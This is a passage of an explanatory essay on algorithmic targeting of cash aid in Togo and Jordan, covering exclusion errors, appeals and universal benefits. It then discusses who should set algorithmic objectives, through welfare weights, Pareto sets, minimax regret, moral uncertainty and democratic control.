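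For the rural expansion later that year, the government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. Aiken and colleagues helped to find them in two steps. They first ranked the cantons using wealth estimates that a machine-learning program made from satellite images. They then surveyed 8,915 phone users in these areas and estimated each person's spending with a proxy means test. They trained a second program to predict these estimates from hundreds of measures in phone records, such as where people made calls, how much they called at night and how they used mobile money. The government had enough money to pay the 29% with the lowest predicted spending.

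The researchers compared this method with others in the rural programme and in a simulated nationwide programme. The table shows the exclusion errors.

| How the programme selects people | Rural Novissi | Whole country (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupation first (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
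| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers first, as in April 2020 | 78% | 76% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | Not tested | 40% |
| Proxy means test | Not tested | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

In the rural programme, the phone method missed fewer poor people than any other method available to the government. Nationally, it did worse than a proxy means test or a scorecard, though Togo lacked the data for either. The comparison also favoured the proxy means test, because the researchers had fitted it to the same survey they used to test it. Proxy means tests become less accurate as they age, and so does the phone method. With a model and phone records about 18 months old, the phone method lost nearly all of its advantage over choosing recipients by area.

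The 53% figure shows only how well one estimate of poverty matched another. The rural survey did not measure spending, so the "true poor" in that test are the people whom the proxy means test ranked lowest. The national simulation used actual spending, so it is better evidence that phone records contain useful information about poverty.

It also shows that giving priority to farm workers, a rule simple enough to announce on the radio, would have missed slightly fewer poor people nationwide than the phone-based method, which used hundreds of inputs. The phone-based method did better in the rural areas, where many of the people being ranked were farm workers.

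### Who is missing from the data

All these error rates leave out people without phones, whom Novissi could not pay by any method. In the earlier survey, 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men. People could register on a borrowed phone if they had their own SIM card, so the gap in access was probably smaller. The researchers found that the phone method did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could check only households that appeared in the phone records. Households that gave no phone number were poorer, spending an average of 1.75 dollars per person a day compared with 2.56.

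Other poor people never got a score. The researchers estimate that only about 40% of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to apply. Of those who tried, 72% succeeded, after an average of four attempts. More radio advertisements or a simpler form might have helped the rest, but a more accurate program would not have.

In Jordan, people who could not use the website often paid a shop to apply for them. One applicant, Misha'al, lives about 35 kilometres from the shop he used and spent 8.5 dinars on bus fare and fees to apply for and withdraw a 101-dinar payment. If a programme counts errors only among applicants, the count would leave out a poorer neighbour who could not afford the bus.

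### Where the poverty line comes from

Officials have to define poverty before they can measure errors, because the definition determines who was wrongly given or denied aid. Jordan put its poverty rate at 15.7% in 2018. A study of the government's survey data, using different adjustments for inflation and household size, found a rate of 22.2% for 2017. The choice of adjustments affects whether a family is eligible for aid, even though it does not look like a political decision.

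Takaful's definition of a household is more openly political. It counts only Jordanian members, and Jordanian women, unlike men, generally cannot pass their citizenship to a foreign spouse or to the children of that marriage. Hiba, a Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children, therefore counts as a household of one. She received two emergency payments of 136 dinars in an earlier round that included such families, before the government changed the rule. If she were selected now, she would get only the minimum of 40 dinars a month. The National Aid Fund replied that an Islamic charity fund helps families regardless of nationality, but Human Rights Watch says the charity's payments are usually small and reach few people. Better data would not correct the exclusion of these family members, because the program applies the rule as written.

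The budget can also act as a poverty line when a programme's errors are counted. Among the phone users surveyed in Togo's eligible areas, about 76% fell below the international poverty line of 1.90 dollars a day, but the programme could pay only 29%. Even if it had selected exactly the poorest 29%, it would have turned away another 47% or so who were below the line, and its exclusion error would still have been zero. Some of the payments counted as errors also went to people whom most observers would call poor.

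Governments must also decide whether aid is for the poorest people or for those who have lost the most. Novissi's first rule, which paid informal workers, did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest, but the government had meant it for people who couldn't work because of the lockdown. Aiken and colleagues suggest that after a disaster, developers could train a similar program to find people whose spending has fallen sharply. A shopkeeper whose spending fell sharply after a flood would then rank above a farmer who has always spent less than the shopkeeper does now.

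### What an applicant can contest

An applicant can most easily contest a factual error. A fund in Jordan refused aid to one man while government records still listed a car he had transferred to someone else 15 days earlier. If he shows the fund the transfer papers, it can correct the record and recalculate his rank.

Objecting to a score is harder when every fact behind it is right. The family with the motorbike and the failed harvest would have to argue that the formula does not fit its case, and an official would need the authority to overrule the score. Takaful's home visits partly allow for this, since the fund may offer more support if an inspector finds severe hardship. But the visits bring back the personal judgement that the formula was meant to limit. One couple said that an interviewer on a video call asked them to point the camera at "something messy".

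An applicant might also object to the weights, for instance by arguing that a car should count for less in a village without piped water, but she would need to know them first. A government has a reason to keep the weights secret, because people may change their behaviour or paperwork to qualify. In Mariam's village, an activist said he had registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his own name. No one had published the weights, but people already knew that cars counted against them. Secrecy therefore prevents only some of the cheating, and it also prevents outsiders from finding bad indicators.

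Takaful told rejected applicants that they were "not among the poorest". No family can check this, since it depends on how poor everyone else is. Another household may also lose its place when one wins an appeal, because the number of payments is fixed.

The fund received about 100,000 appeals in roughly the first nine months of 2022. If all 107 employees assigned to Takaful had worked only on appeals, each would have had about 934 to handle. The fund reported responding to 98% of them, but a response did not have to include a reason. A widow in Amman with four non-citizen children appealed online, and the fund confirmed its decision without explaining it. In a 2020 survey, 75% of applicants did not know they could complain about the registration process.

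Novissi's phone scores would be even harder to contest. A woman could learn that her pattern of night-time calls had raised her estimated wealth, but her phone records would contain no mistake to correct. She could argue only that she is poorer than other people with similar phone use, and proving it would require the kind of detailed interview that the phone method was designed to avoid.

### Changes since 2025

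Jordan has expanded Takaful, now called the unified cash programme, which paid 198,868 households in 2025, according to The Jordan Times. Together with an older monthly programme, it reached about 13.5% of the population. The fund plans to merge the two by the end of 2026, according to Alwakeel News' *الأطفال يشكلون أكثر من 40% من إجمالي المستفيدين من برامج المعونة*, which also mentions updated targeting and a field survey of 36,866 households. The fund says it dealt with every complaint in 2025, though this does not show how many people got a decision changed.

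World Bank money still supports this system. Alwakeel News' *البنك الدولي يصرف 111 مليون دولار لدعم برنامج الحماية الاجتماعية في الأردن* reports that the Bank paid out 111 million dollars and that Jordan's new social registry was delayed. The Bank expected the registry by June 2026 instead of the end of 2025. It also reported work on interim arrangements for complaints. In September 2026 the Bank said Jordan had already passed some of the programme's final targets for 2029, according to Khaberni's *البنك الدولي* (2026).

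Togo has moved away from phone records to a conventional registry. In December 2025 the government adopted a national social protection policy and announced payments of 25,000 francs per household for 700,000 people, its official news site reported in *Protection des plus vulnérables*. allAfrica's *Togo* reports that officials chose the households by their housing, possessions, size and access to water and electricity. Proxy means tests usually use this information. An opposition spokesman welcomed the money but said a single payment did little about the causes of poverty.

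allAfrica's *Togo*, a report on the 2027 budget, describes Novissi's successor, ASTRE, which the World Bank has supported with 100 million dollars. ASTRE's budget will be almost nine times as large in 2027 as in 2026, and the number of direct recipients is due to double to 160,000. The programme relies on a unique identity number and a household registry, which should make it easier to find people without phones, but the registry will need regular updates.

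The Bank's lending in both countries fits poorly with its stated goal of universal social protection, which it committed to with the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 2016 and reaffirmed in its 2022 strategy. The Bank defends targeting as a step toward that goal for governments with little money.

### Whether the budget is fixed

The case for targeting is strong when the budget is fixed. Rural Novissi had about 4 million dollars for 154,238 registrants. Paying everyone equally would give each person 26 dollars, while paying only 29% of them would give each recipient about 89 dollars. Aiken and colleagues compared the two approaches using a version of Atkinson's formula with inequality aversion set at 3, which gives the poorest people very high weight. Every method they tested beat equal payments if the programme paid a suitable share of people. The calculation leaves out the burden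 of applying and the resentment of people who cannot see why a neighbour was paid, but these would have to be large to reverse the result.

A formula may also be fairer than the practical alternative, which in many places is a local official who favours friends. According to a 2022 World Bank report, finance ministries value proxy means tests partly for this reason. The benefit is smaller if nobody can see the formula. Of the 14 people who told Human Rights Watch that they distrusted Takaful's selection, nine believed that personal connections determined who was chosen, though the organisation could not verify this.

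Supporters of universal payments reply that governments choose their budgets. The ILO argues that governments can raise new revenue or move money from other uses, and that the spending can stimulate the economy enough to more than pay for itself. "Universal" usually means everyone in a broad category, such as all children or everyone over 65. A parent can prove a child's age with a birth certificate, nobody has to measure her income, and she can tell at once if an official has wrongly refused her.

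Development Pathways, a consultancy, estimated that a modest set of child, disability and old-age benefits in Jordan would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, less than 1% of the economy's output. The two monthly programmes would cost almost as much, about 254 million dinars a year at their 2025 rate. But the new benefits would spread the money over many more people, so many families who now receive Takaful could get less. The estimated cost would also rise to slightly above 2% of output by 2035.

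In the district with 1,000 households, the universal payment would need a budget of $50,000 instead of $20,000 to give the poor as much in total as targeting does. A rich country could recover some of the difference by taxing better-off households. This is much harder where the government cannot observe incomes, which is also why targeting is inaccurate.

Universal benefits for children and the old would also miss a childless 40-year-old labourer who has lost his job, even if he were poorer than most of the families receiving them. An unemployment benefit could cover him, but only if officials could tell whether an informal worker had lost his job. Human Rights Watch accepts targeted programmes as a way to extend coverage once effective universal ones exist, so Jordan might still need a way to rank people like him.

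## Who should set the objective when people disagree

The staff of Jordan's aid fund decide how much an old car counts against a family, and they keep the answer secret. Applicants and taxpayers may disagree about how much it should count. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed other ways to settle such questions.

### Letting parliament choose the weights

The most direct proposal is for elected representatives to choose and publish the welfare weights. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) has society specify the social welfare function and researchers work out what might happen under each policy. If parliament set the weights, officials could use the same ones for bus routes and business loans, and citizens who disliked them would know what to vote against.

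Stating the aims can also reveal better options. In the Brookings essay, Coyle cites a model in which an algorithm replaces judges in American bail decisions. The prison population falls by 40% with no increase in reoffending, but the algorithm might detain a higher proportion of people from minority groups. Some scholars reply that a legislature could require that equal proportions of each group get bail, and that the algorithm would still do better than judges.

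As with the loan scheme, Coyle objects that many compromises survive only because nobody states the aim. People who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call the danger "coalition fracture", which happens when someone fixes the meaning of an ambiguous term that had allowed different groups to work together. A rural party and an urban party may both support "help for struggling regions". If a programmer asks how much a rural job counts compared with an urban one, the coalition could collapse before anyone gets help.

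But vagueness can also lead to a worse conflict later. Dong and colleagues give the example of Quebec's 1995 sovereignty referendum, which failed by barely a percentage point. The wording left doubt about what a Yes vote would have authorised. Canada later passed the Clarity Act, which lets the House of Commons judge before the vote whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough.

A coalition may also need less precision than Coyle assumes. In the first example of welfare functions, policy B ranks first at any weight between 1.5 and 4, so a party that favours a weight of 2 and a party that favours 3.5 can both support it. Parliament could therefore enact a range of weights and let a program decide only the cases where every weight in the range ranks the same policy first. Ministers would have to decide the rest, which could be most of the hard cases if the range is wide.

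The worst arrangement is probably to keep the law vague and let a language model interpret it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that when a court or agency settles the meaning of a vague term, people can usually see who decided and why, and can appeal. A language model's interpretation typically lacks these safeguards, and many users treat its confident answers as final. The coalition would then lose the benefit of vagueness without parliament voting on what the term means.

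### Showing the trade-offs instead of a score

Some researchers would rather not combine the goals at all. If a finance ministry must decide how to use the revenue from a new carbon tax, for example, a program can discard any policy that is worse than another in every respect and leave politicians to choose among the rest. The climate framework JUSTICE works this way, and Neurath, who rejected any common unit for comparing goals, would have preferred this approach.

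| Use of the revenue | Output | Income of the poorest fifth | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut company tax | +1.0% | +1% | −5% |
| Cut income tax | +0.6% | +4% | −5% |
| Pay everyone the same amount | +0.2% | +6% | −5% |
| Insulate homes | +0.4% | +3% | −9% |
| Cut fuel duty | +0.1% | +2% | −2% |

The ministry can discard the cut in fuel duty, because equal payments do better on all three goals. It cannot discard any of the other four in this way, since switching from one to another always gives a worse result on at least one goal. Economists call these four the Pareto set, and the ministry can identify them without choosing welfare weights.

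Showing the whole set can also reveal compromises that a weighted sum would miss. Suppose the income tax cut raised the incomes of the poorest fifth by 3% instead of 4%. It would still belong to the set, but no weights would rank it first, because either the company tax cut or the equal payments would always score higher. Yet a coalition might well choose it as the middle option.

Someone must still choose among the four, and the program has removed only the easiest case. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about advanced AI systems, which have to balance goals such as being helpful, honest and safe. A system can identify which goals conflict and explain its choice, but people still need a procedure for resolving the conflict. The paper also recommends audits to check whether the stated reason matches what the system does.

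The list of goals is a political choice too. If the ministry leaves out emissions, the income tax cut beats insulation on both remaining goals, so insulation drops out of the options before any politician sees it. If the ministry adds cheap motoring as a goal, the cut in fuel duty becomes an option again.

If a ministry included every goal that anyone cares about, it would discard almost no policies, and the remaining list would be too long to be useful. When two policies' scores are unrelated, the chance that one beats the other on every goal is one in four with three goals and one in 512 with ten.

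### Choosing when the facts are uncertain

These proposals assume that officials know what each policy will do. Manski considers decisions where they don't. Suppose an employment agency must choose between a cash grant and a training course for unemployed people, and nobody knows whether there will be many vacancies next year. The table shows the average benefit per person in euros, with the regret in brackets, calculated as for the sea wall.

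| | Few vacancies | Many vacancies | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | 300 (0) | 300 (600) | **300** | 600 |
| Training | 100 (200) | 900 (0) | 100 | **200** |

A cautious official might use the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the better worst result. It favours the grant. The minimax-regret rule favours training, because the agency would lose at most 200 euros per person by choosing training and 600 by choosing the grant. If the agency could defend a probability for each situation, it could compare average results, and training would have the higher average if the chance of many vacancies was above 25%. Manski recommends minimax regret when nobody can credibly give such a probability.

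Manski's argument is partly about honesty. An agency that doesn't know the facts can make a reasonable choice, but it cannot claim to have found the best one. Researchers often hide their uncertainty by picking one model, sometimes because it is the simplest, and reporting its forecast as if it were certain. Manski calls this "incredible certitude" and says he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

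Minimax regret also accounts for how much harm a mistake does. Medical researchers conventionally design trials with a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a new treatment differs from the old one, and a 10–20% chance of missing a real difference. Manski objects that these percentages stay the same no matter how much patients would lose from each kind of error.

The agency can reduce its largest regret further by dividing people between the two programmes. If 75% get training and 25% get the grant, the largest regret falls from 200 to 150 euros per person. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. If the agency assigns people by lottery, it can also learn which programme works better. But people in the same situation would receive different help, which a legislature might consider unfair.

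Adding an option that won't be chosen can change which option minimax regret selects, a problem similar to the one with the Borda count and the child benefit vote. Suppose someone proposes a public works scheme that would be worth 1,000 euros per person if vacancies were few, but would cost people 200 euros each if there were many. The largest regret is now 700 for the grant, 900 for training and 1,100 for the works scheme. Under minimax regret, the agency should therefore switch from training to the grant, even though it won't adopt the works scheme. Whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result, even if everyone accepts the forecasts.

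### Spreading confidence over moral theories

Officials can be unsure about morals as well as facts. Some philosophers and computer scientists suggest that a decision-maker should give each moral theory a credence, a number for her confidence that it is right, and choose the policy with the best average score, weighted by credence. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how context should shape these credences when developers try to align AI systems with human values.

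Suppose an official has 60% confidence in the utilitarian sum and 40% in the worst-off rule, and must choose between policies A, B and C from the first example. To average the scores, she needs to know how many points of the sum one point under the worst-off rule is worth. The table shows her average at three exchange rates between the two scores.

| Policy | Sum | Worst-off group | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 1 | Rate of 5 |
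|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 20 | **76** | 80 | 112 |
| B | 110 | 40 | 74 | **82** | 146 |
| C | 95 | 45 | 66 | 75 | **147** |

Each policy is best at one of the exchange rates, even though her credences stay the same. Neither theory specifies the rate, because a utilitarian has no reason to say how bad a utilitarian mistake is in Rawlsian terms. She must therefore set it through a further value judgement, which functions much like a welfare weight. Minimax regret would not avoid this judgement, because she would need the same rate to compare regrets under the two theories.

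She could avoid the exchange rate by treating the theories as voters, as the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed. If she uses a Borda count and weights each theory by her confidence in it, policy A wins. But this ignores how strongly each theory favors one policy over another, and adding another policy to the list could change the result.

Some moral theories do not give scores that can be averaged. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses the example of someone who can steal insulin or wait. A utilitarian theory favors stealing and an absolutist one favors waiting, so no plan is best under both. The method can give one theory priority by ranking it higher, but if the two rank equally, the program needs another way to decide. Averaging would be no better, because a theory that treats theft as infinitely bad would determine the result even if the official had only 1% confidence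 in it.

It is also unclear whose degrees of confidence in competing moral theories should count in public policy. A minister who is unsure whether Rawls's theory of justice is right has good reason to be modest, but her uncertainty does not give her the authority to set taxes according to how likely she thinks each theory is to be right. If she instead weights each theory by the share of citizens who support it, she is in effect holding a vote, and an open vote might be better.

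### Democratic control over objectives, data and computing

A company that uses an algorithm for profit has little reason to ask parliament which weights to use. In *The Political Economy of AI* (2024), the University of Oxford economist Kasy argues that the usual problem is a conflict between the people who choose a system's objective and the rest of society. For example, a social network that maximises advertising clicks may harm teenagers' mental health while working exactly as its owners intended. Kasy wants the people affected by a system to control its objective, along with the data and computers it needs.

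He thinks people must control data collectively because machine learning finds patterns that apply to many people. Suppose patients sell their medical records to a health insurer under strict privacy protection. The insurer learns which traits predict an illness and raises premiums for everyone with those traits, including people who sold nothing. No patient could have prevented this by withholding her own record.

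In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre at the City University of New York, Kasy suggested that the law could require anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose its objective. Randomly selected citizens could then debate the objective and perhaps make binding changes. He cites Ireland, where he says 100 randomly selected people met for a year, heard all sides on subjects such as abortion and same-sex marriage, and recommended liberal reforms. But the Irish assemblies only gave advice, and voters decided both issues in referendums.

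Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction* argues that citizens can have a say in an AI system's objective without knowing how a neural network works. They need to understand what the system maximises, what data it uses and what choices it can make. Similarly, people can vote on who has the right of way at a crossing without being car engineers. Autor (2026), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who reviewed the book, finds this a persuasive answer to the objection many people would raise, that ordinary citizens don't understand AI.

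This answer works well for an objective such as "maximise advertising clicks". It is less convincing for the AI Economist, whose designers published the objective but could not intuitively explain the resulting taxes. Tao (2026) argues in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* that Kasy may understate the importance of explaining complex systems, and that Kasy's focus on prediction leaves open questions about AI that generates text or acts by itself. If a ministry disclosed that its language model was trained partly to predict the next word, a citizens' council would learn nothing about how the model balances jobs against inflation. The council would need test results like Chupilkin's.

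A council that deliberates for a year is also too slow to set interest rates or decide who gets aid after a flood. It could choose the weights in advance and review them every few years, much as legislatures give central banks a mandate. But emergencies raise questions that nobody has considered, as when Togo had to decide whom to pay first at the start of the pandemic.

The hardest objection is that a powerful group could capture the body that is supposed to restrain it. Companies could lobby a small council or supply most of its experts. Kasy also favours liquid democracy, in which people can vote on every question or delegate their vote to someone they trust. Under this system, a few celebrities might collect millions of votes. Autor expects some readers to roll their eyes at an appeal to democracy, given the current state of Western democracies. One of Kasy's examples is software that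 helps the American immigration agency choose targets for deportation raids. The agency belongs to an elected government, but the people it deports cannot vote. Giving a government more data and computing power would therefore not necessarily give control to the people affected.

### Objectives that people could accept

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022), a researcher at DeepMind, focuses on how the people who deploy a system can justify it to those who live under it. He starts from Rawls's view that principles of justice apply to a society's "basic structure", meaning major institutions such as its constitution, property law and economy. Gabriel argues that the AI systems that now help decide who receives loans, housing and welfare are part of this structure because they strongly affect people's life chances and can let inequality build up until some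 citizens no longer have equal standing.

Several requirements follow. An organisation's private goals, such as profit, are not enough to justify using AI in these institutions. Developers should test their systems beforehand and explain in plain language how well they perform. The systems must respect basic liberties, which may now include privacy. They should help give people of similar ability similar prospects, whatever their race or class. Any inequality they produce must be to the greatest benefit of the worst-off.

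Jordan's Takaful programme would have difficulty meeting this standard. Rawls held that citizens should be able to know and accept the grounds on which institutions shape their lives, but the aid fund keeps its weights secret. The rule that leaves out Hiba's Syrian husband and their children is public, but the government would still have to give her a reason she could accept as an equal citizen.

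Finding an objective that everyone could accept is difficult. Rawls's principle for the worst-off would favour policy C over B, because C gives the poorer group 5,000 more, although it gives the richer group 20,000 less. Many reasonable people would reject that trade-off. Libertarians would reject the whole comparison, since they consider a distribution just if it results from property rights and voluntary exchange.

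A government also cannot avoid the dispute by trying to be neutral. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites Rawls's own view that no state can be neutral in its effects, because its institutions always help some ways of life more than others. So although Gabriel's standard can rule out secret weights and purely private goals, people who accept it could still disagree about A, B and C.

### Leaving some decisions to people

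Another answer is to keep some decisions away from powerful optimisers. Kasy's argument is that a program ignores whatever nobody can measure, and the damage increases as the program gets better at maximising what it can measure. Economists know this problem from performance pay. Teachers paid according to test results have a reason to neglect everything the test leaves out.

Kasy gives the example of an employment agency that penalises people who refuse a job proposal and uses machine learning to maximise the share of proposals that lead to employment. The program may learn to send a qualified nurse to a cleaning job because she is very likely to get it. She then loses skills and income while the agency's results improve. He argues that learning the objective from people's behaviour would not solve this, because such a method can only adjust the weights on outcomes that someone has measured.

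Defenders of automation can reply that human decisions have hidden weights too. A caseworker may favour people who resemble her without knowing it. Kasy himself notes that it is easier to find out what a program would have done than what a person would have done. An auditor can re-enter the data for the family with the failed harvest, leaving out the motorbike, and see whether the family gets aid. If he asks a caseworker what she would have decided, he has to trust her answer.

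This reply is strong where the main danger is prejudice and the program already has the relevant facts, but weaker where the form leaves out an important fact. A home visit like Takaful's can reveal the failed harvest, while the program will give the same wrong answer every time the auditor runs it. An agency could let caseworkers overrule the score if they write down their reasons, and then check whether some groups benefit from this more than others.

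### A world economy without a world electorate

All these proposals require a group of people with the authority to decide, and no such group covers the whole world economy. Existing international bodies allocate votes in very different ways. In the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend mainly on the size of its economy, so the United States has about a sixth of the votes and India has less than 3%. In the United Nations General Assembly, India and Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, each have one vote.

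Philosophers also disagree about whether people in different countries owe one another a fair distribution. Rawls did not extend his principle for the worst-off to the whole world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined two equally rich countries, one of which industrialises while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich as the second. Rawls thought taxing the first to benefit the second would be unacceptable, though he believed rich countries should help poor ones establish decent institutions. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that citizens owe one another economic justice because a shared state imposes laws on them in their name, and the world has no such state.

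*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) draws on philosophers who disagree with Rawls. Thomas Pogge argues that rich and poor countries share a history of colonialism and slavery, depend on the same natural resources, and belong to one economic order that maintains inequality. If so, Rawls's two countries are a poor model of the real world, because most poor countries did not become poor by choosing leisure. The paper also cites an estimate by Hickel and others that poor and middle-income countries lost 242 trillion dollars to rich ones through unequal exchange between 1990 and 2015. That estimate values the poorer countries' labour and resources at rich countries' prices, a method that already depends on a view of what a fair price would be.

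They prefer the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people can actually do and be, such as whether they can live in good health or take part in decisions that affect them. In Nussbaum's version, everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each capability, and rich countries should give poorer ones a substantial part of their national income. A government could use this idea to set a limited global duty. It might count people below the minimum equally wherever they live, and give extra weight to its own citizens only above that level. It would still have to decide where to set the minimum.

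The dispute matters less for decisions about harming foreigners than for decisions about aiding them. Suppose a carbon rule costs a country's citizens 10 million dollars and prevents 40 million dollars of damage abroad. The rule passes a cost-benefit test if a dollar abroad counts for more than a quarter of a dollar at home. Someone who agrees with Nagel could still support it, because a duty not to harm foreigners does not depend on sharing a state with them. The same person could consistently oppose a tax that sent 10 million dollars to poor people abroad.

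Poorer countries also have little influence over the rules for AI itself. Sahebi and Formosa argue that the European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China write rules that other countries must follow in practice. Erman and Furendal (2022), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that much of the remaining guidance consisted of non-binding ethical principles from transnational organisations. They argue that fair governance must also cover how the benefits and burdens of AI are distributed, and should work through a range of basic institutions, not only through rules about AI.

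Before setting interest rates or carbon prices, governments could at least publish the weight they give to people abroad and invite other governments to respond. The company with a dollar debt would then know how much weight the US government gave its losses, but its owners and workers would still have no vote in the United States.
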